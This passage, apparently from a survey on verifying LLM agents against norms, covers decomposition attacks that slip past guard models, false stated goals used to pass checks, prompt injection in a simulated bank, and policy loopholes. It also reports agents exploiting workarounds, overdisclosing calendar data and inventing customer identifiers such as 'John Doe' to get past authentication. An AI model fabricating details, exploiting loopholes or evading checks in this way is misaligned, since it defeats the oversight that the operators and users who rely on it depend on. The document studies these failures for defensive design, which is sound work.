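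To check whether the tasks were too easy to need a capable agent, the researchers gave them whole to a small model whose safety training had been removed. It refused none of them but completed none. A person with only a weak model would therefore gain something by splitting a task and giving the parts to a stronger one.

The researchers also showed the parts to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models did not receive the parent task or the neighbouring parts, and they labelled about 97% of the parts as harmless. The researchers had designed the parts to look harmless and used the guard models to confirm that they did, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often guard models miss harmful requests in general. People who reviewed a sample of 150 parts agreed with the guard models in at least 94% of cases.

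A guard model that passes 97% of individual parts would pass all six parts of an average task about 83% of the time (0.97 to the power of 6) if it flagged parts independently of each other. It would therefore flag something in about one task in six. A provider could act on these occasional flags only if it could tell which requests belonged together.

### Checking the parent goal

A partial fix is to check the top goal before any of its subgoals. The refusal rates for whole tasks in DecompBench suggest that this works fairly well when the user states a harmful goal openly. It doesn't help when the user never states the goal, nor does it help with Dana's trip, where the top goal is harmless and the violation comes from how the assistant pursues it.

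A designer can also give the check the parent goal, so that it judges each subgoal together with its purpose. This helps when the purpose affects whether a subgoal is acceptable. For example, "Open the approvals page" is reasonable if the parent goal is to find out whether the manager has replied, but worrying if the parent goal is to get the trip approved without asking.

But a parent goal doesn't reveal what else the agent has done for it. Given the goal "Dana is in Lyon by Tuesday at nine", a ticket for 310 euros looks just as acceptable as before. Pandey and colleagues measured this in an experiment where an agent shared information from a calendar. The user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure in total, and every single disclosure was within the rules. The researchers ran the agent 60 times with each of three guards:

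| Guard | Runs in which the agent disclosed too much |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Tests each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Tracks total disclosure | 0 of 60 |

Keeping a running total solved the problem and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs, while knowing the purpose made no measurable difference. The agent used Qwen3-30B. A second agent, using Gemma-4, never disclosed too much even without a guard, so how often the problem arises depends on the model. This was one task with one clear limit, and a running total is less useful when nobody can quantify the harm.

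Passing the parent goal down also fails if the stated goal is false. A user, or an agent searching for a way past the check, can invent a purpose that fits every subgoal. Each subgoal will then pass a test of whether it serves the stated goal.

### Writing norms for a subtask within its parent task

Norms can also refer to the parent task directly. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, write a prohibition as F_y z, which means that z must not occur while the agent is carrying out task y. Here z can be a subtask or a state of the world. In their example, an agent travels from Aberdeen to Paris under this norm:

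F_travel(X,Y) at(london)

The agent's library contains a method for flying through an intermediate city. If the agent chooses London, it will be in a forbidden state during the task of travelling to Paris, so the plan violates the norm. A check on the subtask "fly from London to Paris" alone might find nothing wrong.

This lets a designer forbid a combination without forbidding either part everywhere. The adviser's firm could forbid reading B's file during the task "prepare advice for A" but allow it for other work. However, the firm has to anticipate each bad combination, and the norm applies only during the parent task. If the adviser reads B's file while tidying the archive on Monday and starts advising A on Tuesday, she never breaks the norm. Fong found the same weakness in checks based on a stack. The norm also depends on the agent labelling its tasks honestly, so an agent can get around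 it by stating a false top goal.

### Keeping a record

A record of earlier steps can cover both Monday and Tuesday if it contains the right facts. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending them. The adviser's firm would have the same problem if its check stored file names, because the check would miss a copy of A's file saved under another name.

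*Tether* (2026) addresses this by attaching labels to data and carrying them forward. It first runs each action in an isolated copy of the system and observes what the action does, including network connections made from inside a script. If an agent copies a confidential file into a summary, the summary gets the label too, so one rule about confidential data can cover a chain of any number of steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes writing such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, so that people can reuse and verify them. Developers can already program a check to store history, but they have to write new code for each application.

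The record also has to cover all the parts. Kothamasu and colleagues describe a proposal to store each user's most recent requests and test whether they add up to something harmful. They point out that a user can open several accounts, or give different parts to different models, so that no single provider has all the requests. A record of only recent requests also fails if the user makes enough unrelated requests between the parts to push the early ones out. And a separate record for each person misses cooperation between people. For example, two advisers could each read a different client's file and then discuss what they read.

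Liao and colleagues suggest searching past conversations for requests that may belong with the current one, then judging them together. A search for similar wording can miss these requests. Someone building a robot, for example, might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The researchers therefore trained a small model to find requests that serve the same purpose, and it did this better than much larger general-purpose models. The provider would have to store and search people's conversations, and the search couldn't reach requests sent to another company.

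Separate accounts matter less if the record is kept for the thing at risk. Dana's employer could track total spending for the trip, which would include both tickets even if different assistants bought them. In DecompBench, the parts come together in one office's files and databases, so whoever runs those systems could log every change, whichever account made it. When a person combines the answers outside the system, as Glukhov and colleagues assume, there is no such place to keep a record.

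## What do written norms miss?

Even a check that has a complete history of the agent's actions depends on the norms it applies. *PolicyBank* (2026) defines a policy gap as a case where the written policy and the policy people need differ on at least one action in at least one situation. A gap can arise when a harmful act also fits a harmless description, when nobody thought of a case, when two norms conflict, or when translating a rule into code changes its meaning. An agent that searches for ways around a refusal makes all of these gaps more dangerous.

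### One act, many descriptions

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to sort out her expenses, and it posts the subgoal "tidy the records". No norm forbids tidying, so the subgoal passes the check. The assistant then tidies the records by deleting the receipts for all past trips, including a trip that an auditor is investigating, which destroys evidence.

Jahn and colleagues discuss this problem because GRACE's moral module permits types of behaviour, while the agent inside it carries out single actions. They distinguish three levels:

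- A primitive action is something the agent does directly, such as one command to delete a file.
- A macro action is a series of primitive actions together with the states of the world that they lead to.
- A macro action type is a description that some macro actions fit and others don't, such as "tidy the records".

Norms mostly concern types of action. People have reasons to respect privacy, but no reasons for or against producing a particular string of characters. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder, and only some of these descriptions matter morally.

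GRACE's guard has to connect the levels. For a proposed action a in state s, it looks for a permitted type φ such that:

a ⊨ₛ φ

This means that doing a in state s accords with φ. Jahn and colleagues write that the test may be exact in some settings and "probabilistic at best" in others, because an action's results can be uncertain.

Read literally, the condition is too weak for Dana's receipts. Deleting them does accord with "tidy the records", so the guard would approve it. To close the gap, a designer would have to prove two things about every action the guard approves, for every state the agent might be in given what it has observed:

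1. The action accords with at least one permitted type.
2. The action accords with no forbidden type.

The second proof is much harder because it requires a complete list of forbidden types, a definition of each that a program can apply, and a model of the world that includes the relevant facts. Deleting a receipt may be harmless on Monday but destroy evidence on Tuesday if an auditor opens an investigation in between. If the model leaves out investigations, we can't use a proof about the model to distinguish the two deletions. Jahn and colleagues leave the formal definition of types to future work.

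For now, the best remedy is to narrow the subgoal and the tools together. The designer could replace "tidy the records" with "move old records to the archive", and provide a tool that can move files but not delete or overwrite them. The designer's proof then has to cover only the tool. But the assistant becomes less useful, because it can no longer remove duplicates.

### Harms that nobody listed

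In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited two written policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which LLM agents handle customer service for a fictional airline and shop. Cao asked whether each clause covers the situation, settles borderline cases and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. Cao found 17 loopholes, meaning points where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text, and 15 of them were in the airline's policy. Only five showed up in the agents' failed runs, so a tester who studied only those runs would have missed the other 12.

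One loophole is in the rule that the airline's agent may offer compensation after "changing or cancelling" a reservation. The models usually concluded that a customer who kept the booking didn't qualify. The benchmark's answer key is based on the more generous reading, and in two tasks that depended on this clause, only one of 24 runs matched the key.

Real policies are probably more ambiguous than the short, clearly worded rules in most benchmarks for agents. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark based on a real retail policy spread over several documents, describes ambiguity as inherent in such policies.

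Some gaps come from vague words. Suppose Dana's employer allows "a hotel at a reasonable price". A program can apply this only if someone turns "reasonable" into a number, or if a person or a language model judges each case. A limit of 150 euros is easy to check but fails during a trade fair, when every room in Lyon costs 200. A person or model can allow for the fair, but two judges may disagree, and Dana can't know in advance what she may book. A sensible compromise is to approve anything below 120 euros, refuse anything above 250 and ask a person about the rest.

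A designer also has to decide what happens when no rule applies. Default-allow lets the agent do anything no rule forbids, while default-deny lets it do only what a rule permits. Either set of rules will have omissions. If a prohibition is missing, the agent may do harm without anyone noticing, whereas a missing permission stops it from doing something useful, and the person who wanted it done will usually complain. Default-deny is therefore the better choice for actions that are hard to undo.

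*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an LLM agent that uses both defaults for email. The agent can write only to addresses on a fixed list, and a separate set of rules blocks messages that contain passwords or details of the system's internals. A further layer scores messages for risk. This makes sense because a designer can list the people an agent should write to, but not every acceptable sentence. Brady ran the agent for 23 days with one operator and claims no safety guarantee, so the case illustrates the design but doesn't show how well it works.

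*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) provides better evidence from a simulated bank. It describes a program that turns written policies into rules for checking tool calls. One rule permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. The researchers hid instructions in the bank's data that told the agent to pay an attacker. The agent never paid the attacker's account in 288 tests, but in eight it sent the money to someone in the account's history, which the policy permitted. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill itself.

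Jahn and colleagues doubt that anyone can write adequate rules in advance for a general-purpose agent, so their system, GRACE, relies on case-by-case advice. The advisor gives a reason with each correction, which lets GRACE apply the correction wherever the same reason holds.

But individual rulings can contradict each other, as happened when the maintainers of τ²-bench revised it. Cao reports that for all seven airline tasks affected by loopholes, they edited the customers' instructions or the expected answers and left the policy unchanged. The policy doesn't make clear whether a customer whose fare doesn't allow flight changes may upgrade the ticket in order to make one. Two of the tasks depend on this, and the maintainers permitted it in one and refused it in the other. One extra sentence in the policy would have settled both. Advice on cases is a good way to find missing rules, but someone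 then has to write them down. An audit like Cao's can find some missing rules before the agent makes a mistake.

### Norms that clash

Two reasonable norms can require incompatible actions. The imaginary therapy assistant starts with rules about privacy and the patient's wishes, and Jahn and colleagues give the patient's wishes priority. Suppose a patient asks the assistant to send his session notes to his sister. The priority order decides the case as follows:

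1. The moral module establishes the facts. The notes are private, and the patient wants his sister to have them.
2. Both rules apply. The privacy rule favours withholding the notes, and the rule about wishes favours sending them.
3. The assistant can't do both, so the module compares the priorities and sets the privacy rule aside for this request.
4. The assistant may send the notes.

The privacy rule stays in the system, so the assistant would still withhold the notes from a stranger. This is an advantage over deleting or rewriting the rule each time it gets in the way.

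The same order gives a bad answer if the patient asks for another patient's address. The address is private, but the patient wants it, so the rule about wishes takes priority again. The designer has to think of an exception for other people's data before someone makes the request.

A priority order can also leave a conflict unresolved. Jahn and colleagues rank rules, but not two applications of the same rule. If the patient asks on Monday that his sister be given the notes and on Tuesday that she not be, the two wishes rank equally. A designer could add a rule that the later wish prevails. Finding all such cases gets harder as rules are added, since 20 rules form 190 pairs, although most will never conflict.

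Some methods reduce the work. De Sanctis and colleagues give a rule a scope, such as training time or mealtime, so rules for different activities don't apply at the same moment. SLEEC rules keep exceptions inside the rule they modify, so nobody has to rank each exception against every other rule. Brady's agent resolves norms with a fixed procedure that logs the steps behind each verdict, and Brady tested it on every combination of the propositions it uses. Exhaustive tests can reveal combinations that produce no verdict, but someone still has to read the verdicts to notice that the assistant would hand over another patient's address.

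### Rules that change meaning in translation

People write norms in ordinary language, but most of the checks described so far need them in a formal one. Designers increasingly use language models to translate them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck and reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the correct meaning.

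Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Each test item describes a planning problem in English, and the model must write the starting state and the goal in PDDL, a standard language for automated planners. The problems come from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Because the same problem can have many correct translations, *Planetarium* turns each answer into a graph of objects and relations, adds any facts the goal implies, and checks whether the result matches the graph of a correct translation.

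GPT-4o, with no training on the task, produced these results:

| Test | Share of translations that passed |
|---|---|
| A program can parse the translation | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve the problem | 94.4% |
| The problem is the one in the description | 24.8% |

More than nine in ten of the wrong translations were therefore solvable, so a designer who tested only whether the planner produced a plan would have accepted them. The 34.2% figure is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on the benchmark's examples. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for mathematics, where a translation that compiles may still state the wrong theorem.

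The models understood the text better than their low scores suggest. Many errors came from declaring types for objects in worlds that don't use types, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these errors. The scores are also out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave newer models about 60 problems from Planetarium and let them revise each answer up to twice after automatic feedback. The table shows how many final answers had the correct meaning.

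| Model | Without an example | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

On problems with quantities or durations, the two stronger models reproduced the reference solution only 7% to 25% of the time. This test is stricter because it rejects some answers that express the same problem differently.

Planetarium also contains no norms. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by adding one sentence to each problem, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. This often halved the share of correct plans, whether the models planned directly or translated the problem for a planner. Performance fell by about 30% even for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested.

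In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small language model sorted 443 rules from institutional policies into permissions, obligations and prohibitions, and got 86.9% right. But it classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, partly because "may" is ambiguous. An assistant that makes this error might treat "employees may stay overnight" as an order to book a hotel. Results for legal texts are more encouraging. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) found promising agreement between models' and experts' translations of an Australian telecommunications code into formal logic.

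Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the rules a model extracted from the airline policy, and 13% of those from the shop policy, could not work as written. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools it needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Another required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

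Simple tests caught these defects. The compiler compares each rule with the list of tools and the inputs they accept, then repairs or rejects rules that can't work. The researchers also replayed the rules on past conversations, which exposed one that would have blocked 95.9% of a tool's calls in successful runs. With the surviving rules, the share of data-changing calls that violated the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. That count covers only the clauses in the researchers' formal version of the policy, so it would miss any harm that their version left out.

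A rule can be enforced correctly and still misstate the policy it was translated from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if the original text and the formal policy allow the same things in every state the system can reach. Nobody can prove this when the original is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers a practical substitute. The translator splits the policy into numbered requirements and checks that each has a rule. A language model then translates each rule back into English without access to the original, and compares the result with the requirement. This should expose a permission that was mistranslated as an obligation, but it won't expose a requirement that was left out of the original policy.

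### Why search finds the gaps

A small gap in the norms may seem unimportant if an agent is unlikely to find it by chance. Suppose there are 100 ways to get Dana a ticket, ten of them are harmful, and the norms forbid nine of those ten. An agent choosing at random from the remaining 91 would do harm about 1% of the time.

If the harmful options are the quickest because they skip the manager's approval, a planner that looks for the quickest permitted option will choose the tenth one every time. That option probably takes about as long as the nine forbidden ones, since it uses a similar shortcut. If the employer then forbids it too, the planner moves on to the next shortcut that the norms don't cover, much as the grid agent waited until a traffic ban expired.

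Cao's audit contains real examples of gaps in written norms. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights, but its policy doesn't settle whether a customer may cancel the flight and book another, or upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. Each step can be permissible, but together they produce the change that the airline wanted to prevent. Of the three models in the study, GPT-5 explored workarounds most often and Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most cautious. Cao regards both responses as defensible, so these runs show that agents find gaps, but not that they cause harm by using them. Dantas and colleagues cite a more worrying study, in which blocked agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

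One reply is to give the agent few options to search. If Dana's assistant has only a few large plans, a developer can inspect every alternative to a refused plan in advance. The norms can then be quite incomplete without causing trouble, because they need to cover only what those plans can do.

The shop in τ²-bench supports this reply. Its policy has two loopholes, but its tools contain 32 checks, and changing an order's items gives the order a new status that blocks further changes. An agent therefore can't combine several steps into a workaround. Neither loophole affected any task in 1,368 runs. The airline's tools allow one change after another, and the loopholes in its policy affected seven of 50 tasks. Cao warns that the airline's policy is also more complicated, so two examples can't show how much of the difference is due to the tools.

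A small library protects only against combinations that its plans can't produce, so the assistant could still split a fare into two tickets. Many LLM agents also have general tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which permit too many combinations for anyone to inspect. For these agents, writing norms about results instead of methods helps. A limit on the total cost of an unapproved trip covers split tickets, upgrades and routes that nobody has thought of, if the check can calculate what each step will cost.

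## What does checking cost in computation and in finished work?

A check that looks ahead has to simulate what the agent might do, and the computation this takes depends on how many possible futures it considers. Suppose an agent has b options for each subgoal and makes d successive choices before it reaches its goal. Simulating only the agent's preferred option at each choice takes d steps, while simulating every option means exploring b^d paths.

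The table shows this calculation for three options per subgoal, assuming each simulated step takes a millisecond and the check simulates each step only once, even if several paths share it.

| Choices in a row | Time for the preferred path | Number of paths | Time for all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 milliseconds | 59,049 | About 89 seconds |
| 20 | 20 milliseconds | About 3.5 billion | About 60 days |

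### One path or all of them

Hübner and colleagues' first simulation follows only the preferred path, so it takes linear time. The search for alternatives takes exponential time, because a different choice at any point might help. This search takes longest when no alternative works, since the agent has to rule out every one before it drops the goal. Hübner and colleagues therefore run the process only when the agent is about to commit to a new goal.

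The search can take much less computation if many paths lead to the same situation. The agent in the traffic zone experiment can move in eight directions or wait, so ten steps allow 9^10 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. But after ten steps it can't be more than ten squares from its start, so a search that checks each combination of square and time once has at most 1,771 cases. An office assistant benefits less from this shortcut, because two paths rarely leave its emails, files and bookings in the same state.

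ν-BDI limits the cost by stopping each simulation at the end of the current plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues contrast this fixed horizon with full planning, which can be much harder. They also suggest simulating identical steps only once. In their flood example, six options with three steps each would take 18 simulated steps. All six begin by isolating the same area, and they use only three different evacuations, so sharing reduces the total to 10. A strict filter that abandons an option at its first violation needs only 7.

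The number of options can still grow quickly. A plan with three blanks and 20 possible values for each has up to 8,000 options, and the agent has to update its norms after every simulated action. Meneguzzi and colleagues left to future work a detailed analysis of how much computation this takes.

The agent designed by Shams and colleagues has more plans to consider because it compares all of them, including those that break norms, and its actions can overlap in time. If an agent could start any combination of three actions at each of ten moments, it would have 8 choices each time and over a billion possible sequences. Good solvers can discard many of these without listing them, but not in every case.

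### Which checking problems are hard?

Checking a single, complete run is usually easy. A program goes through the steps in order and compares each with the norms that apply, so the work grows roughly with the number of steps times the number of norms. The hard problems arise when the program must also work out how a run came about or consider many possible runs.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in 2015 that deciding whether a list of actions fits a task hierarchy, which specifies how tasks break down into subtasks, is NP-complete. A proposed explanation of the list is quick to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. The difficulty comes from tasks whose steps can mix. If Dana's assistant books two trips at once, its log may show two searches followed by two payments, and the program has to work out which payment belongs to which trip. If the hierarchy fixes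 the order of subtasks and the agent finishes each task before starting the next, the problem resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar, which takes polynomial time.

A subgoal check inside a BDI agent avoids this problem, because the agent's intentions already record which subgoal each step serves. A check that receives only a log of tool calls may have to infer which subgoal each call served.

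Finding a plan in a task hierarchy is harder still. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in 1994 that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can correctly answer in every case whether a suitable plan exists. Their result assumes that a task can contain itself and that the steps of different tasks can mix. The problem becomes decidable if no task can contain itself, or if the agent always completes subtasks in a fixed order, although solving it may still take exponential time. ν-BDI has a related limit. Meneguzzi and colleagues can guarantee that calculating a plan's effects will finish only if plans don't keep calling further plans forever.

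Businesses face a similar problem when they check their procedures against regulations. A business process is a diagram of tasks with choices and parallel branches, so one diagram stands for many possible runs. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 runs, and two parallel branches of five tasks each can interleave in 252 ways. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen studied processes without loops, subject to conditional obligations with deadlines. They proved in 2015 that deciding whether at least one run complies is NP-complete. Deciding whether every run complies is coNP-complete, so a violating run is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out violating runs in polynomial time.

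The second question is whether any way of pursuing a goal could break a rule, which an employer would ask before giving an assistant the goal. Hübner and colleagues avoid this question by checking only whether the agent's preferred way would break a rule. That check is enough only if the agent then does what it predicted, without changing course halfway.

### Restrictions that make checking fast

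These results concern the worst case, which a designer can often exclude by limiting what norms and plans can express. N-2APL, the scheduling design for agents with more duties than time, leaves out conditional norms and assumes that certain plans, called atomic, never run at the same time as each other. With these limits, choosing which plans to execute is tractable, according to Meneguzzi and colleagues.

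N-2APL's priorities also reduce the computation. Suppose an agent has 20 goals and sanctions to consider, each with its own priority, which form about a million combinations. Because one item outranks any number of lower ones, the agent can go through them from highest to lowest priority and keep each one that still fits into the schedule. That takes 20 decisions, and the agent never has to revisit one. If the items earned points that added up, as in ν-BDI, several small items might together be worth more than a large one, and the agent could have to compare many combinations.

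The BIO framework takes linear time to work out what a set of rules implies, but its rules can't contain variables. A company with 200 employees and 50 destinations might therefore need 10,000 copies of a single travel rule, one for each combination of employee and destination, and the running time would grow with the number of copies.

### What a check costs in an LLM agent

A rule written in code takes little time to apply. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec, which tests an LLM agent's actions against rules in a small formal language, takes milliseconds per rule. AgentProof checks the diagram of an agent's workflow before anyone runs it, and takes less than a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes. Such measurements are rare. AgentSpec was the only one of the six run-time systems Dantas and colleagues compared that had a figure in milliseconds, and none of the studies in their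 survey measured how much longer a whole task took.

A check that uses a language model takes more computation, because the model has to read the context each time. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, an earlier version of the airline and shop benchmark that Cao audited. In the simplest design, a language model proposes a tool call or a reply and the system carries it out immediately. In the checked design, the same model acts first as a planner that suggests the next step, then as an actor that turns the step into a specific action, and finally as a verifier that approves or rejects the action. The verifier's instructions include safety rules drawn from the airline's or shop's policy.

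| Average per conversation | Calls, simple design | Calls, checked design | Tokens, simple design | Tokens, checked design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 11.6 | 25.0 | 32,500 | 90,100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 13.1 | 26.3 | 32,100 | 83,300 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 18.0 | 29.7 | 58,300 | 128,700 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 18.4 | 29.7 | 52,900 | 107,700 |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The checked design used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls but 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, because the planner's and verifier's messages lengthen the text that later calls process. Some conversations used far more tokens than average. With GLM-4-9B as the airline's agent, the longest 5% of checked conversations by token count used at least 335,000 tokens each.

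These figures overstate the computation that checking alone requires, since the checked design also adds a planner. Sah and colleagues didn't test a verifier without a planner. The added expense is modest for short conversations. At one dollar per million tokens, the extra 57,600 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B in the airline setting would cost about six cents.

Checking every subgoal of a larger task takes more computation and time. Suppose a task has three subgoals, each of those has three more, and each of those has three more again. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 subgoals. If a language model reads 5,000 tokens and takes one second for each check, the checks add 195,000 tokens and 39 seconds. The agent could save time by checking all the subgoals on each level at the same time, in three rounds instead of 39. But then the check on one subgoal couldn't take into account what the agent did for the others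 on that level. If the agent split a fare into two purchases, both might pass because neither was on record yet.

### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the extra computation and longer exchanges that checking causes. They also measured what happened to the agents' work. They gave each agent 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, three times each, with another language model playing the customer. A task counted as completed if the final state of the database matched the correct answer. It counted as safely completed only if the agent also committed no violation at any point in the conversation. The violations were:

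- changing a customer's data before verifying who the customer was,
- carrying out an irreversible transaction without presenting a summary and getting the customer's explicit confirmation,
- using made-up details, such as an invented customer identifier.

With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet the agents rarely completed a task safely:

| | Completed, simple design | Completed safely, simple design | Completed, checked design | Completed safely, checked design |
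|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The share of tasks completed safely was between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one, so the figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' conclusion from this study that enforcement reduces it. The verifier roughly doubled the computation and did little for safety, but it hardly changed the share of tasks completed, safely or not, apart from a small drop for GLM-4-9B in the airline setting.

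The agents took unsafe routes even when nothing had blocked them. In some conversations, a block may have led them to another unsafe route, which is the usual explanation for the low figures. In one shop conversation without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the system accepted this, and the task counted as completed. Sah and colleagues counted made-up details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations.

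The verifier also had a good chance of approving a search for an invented name, because its instructions required it to approve tools that search for data, which an agent needs to identify a customer. Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. This check would take less computation than a language model and be harder to fool, but it would also need to accept identifiers that customers supply.

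A high interception rate can hide frequent failures, because one violation makes the whole conversation unsafe. If an agent attempts ten forbidden actions and each has a 94.1% chance of being stopped, at least one gets through about 46% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

Conversations in which the verifier rejected something give a rough idea of how much work a block costs. Sah and colleagues sorted all 1,980 conversations that had a verifier, including those from a version without the policy rules:

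| What went wrong along the way | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3% |
| The verifier rejected an action | 18.7% |
| A tool call failed with an error | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection on its own was associated with a drop of only 2.6 percentage points in the success rate, less than for an ordinary tool error. The verifier may not have caused even this drop, since difficult tasks probably lead to more rejections. These agents seldom succeeded overall, including after a rejection, which is the result Sah and colleagues emphasise.

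Some recovered well. In one airline conversation, a customer asked for a refund on a flight supposedly booked ten hours earlier. The booking was more than 24 hours old and didn't qualify, and the verifier rejected the agent's plan to refund it. The agent then explained the rule, held to it when the customer objected, and offered to transfer the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome.

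Allowing more attempts wouldn't have helped much. The system let an action through after three rejections in a row, which happened in only 28 conversations. In those, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the agent failed to act on it.

Nobody has independently replicated the study, and Dantas and colleagues give its main finding their lowest rating for certainty. Both models are also small and well behind the best models of late 2026. Results from an agent that completes a fifth of its tasks are weak evidence of how much a verifier would reduce the finished work of an agent that completes most of them.

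### How false alarms add up

A check can also stop harmless work by mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the probability that a harmless task with n checks triggers no false alarms is (1 − f)^n. The table shows the share of harmless tasks that would trigger at least one.

| False-positive rate per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
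| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

A check that correctly passes 99% of harmless steps would interrupt nearly two thirds of harmless tasks with 100 steps. To let 95% of those tasks finish without interruption, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 2,000.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A check that misclassifies one kind of payment will flag it every time, so its mistakes will cluster in the tasks that need such payments. In the extreme case, a 1% false-positive rate would mean that 1% of tasks are wrongly flagged at every step and the other 99% never are. The average loss is then much smaller than if errors were independent, but an employee whose job consists of those payments would find the assistant useless.

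*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to check an agent's tool calls before execution, given the user's request and the earlier steps. In tests on prepared examples, the model wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe cases and missed 13.6% of unsafe ones. TS-Guard, another guard model, wrongly flagged fewer safe cases (5.6%) but missed more unsafe ones (25.3%). A third, AgentDoG, wrongly flagged 73.5% of safe cases and missed 1.2% of unsafe ones.

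If a check has a false-positive rate of 21.6% per step and its errors are independent, only about 9% of harmless ten-step tasks would raise no false alarm. Agents with StepGuard did far better than that on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the data an agent reads, scoring 90.7 out of 100 for completing their legitimate tasks. The prepared examples are probably harder to judge than most ordinary steps, and an agent may be able to continue after a false alarm. The formula shows how quickly errors can accumulate, but a designer has to measure the actual loss by running the agent with and without the check.

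Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard and other guards with the same agent on three benchmarks. On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the score for useful work fell by an average of 2.8 points. Useful work fell much more on AgentHarm, which includes openly malicious requests as well as harmless ones. The score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell from 70.9 to 52.8, a drop of about a quarter. None of the other guards clearly achieved a good balance between preventing harm and completing useful work on AgentHarm either.

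Training can improve the balance. An earlier version of StepGuard labeled too many safe examples as unsafe, so Zheng and colleagues gave more weight during training to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was labeling less accurately. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on safe examples by 3.1 points and lowered it on unsafe ones by 1.9. The agent's score for useful work rose by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points on each.

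A check can even increase the amount of finished work if it helps the agent find a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which restricts what a model can write as it composes a tool call, so that the call is compliant from the start. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance in airline and shop tasks rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its score for useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The rules in those tasks mostly concern the order of steps, such as verifying a customer before changing an order, so the compliant action is often also the next step towards finishing the task. But when a norm forbids the only way to reach a goal, the agent has to give up the goal or ask for permission.

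## How are plans checked in agents built on language models?

A BDI agent stores its plans as data and uses that data to decide what to do next. An LLM agent usually does neither. To check its plans early, a designer has to make the agent write each plan in a form a program can read, and then make it follow the plan.

### Planning before acting

The step-by-step loop that many LLM agents run in is known as ReAct, for "reason and act". It gives a designer tool calls to check, but no plan. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model plans the whole task before it calls any tools. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* divides the work among up to four components:

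1. The planner, usually a strong language model, turns the request into a structured list of steps. Each step can name the tool it needs.
2. The verifier checks the plan. It can be a person, another language model or an ordinary program.
3. The refiner fixes the problems that the verifier found, though the planner can also do this itself.
4. The executor carries out the steps. It can be a smaller model or plain code.

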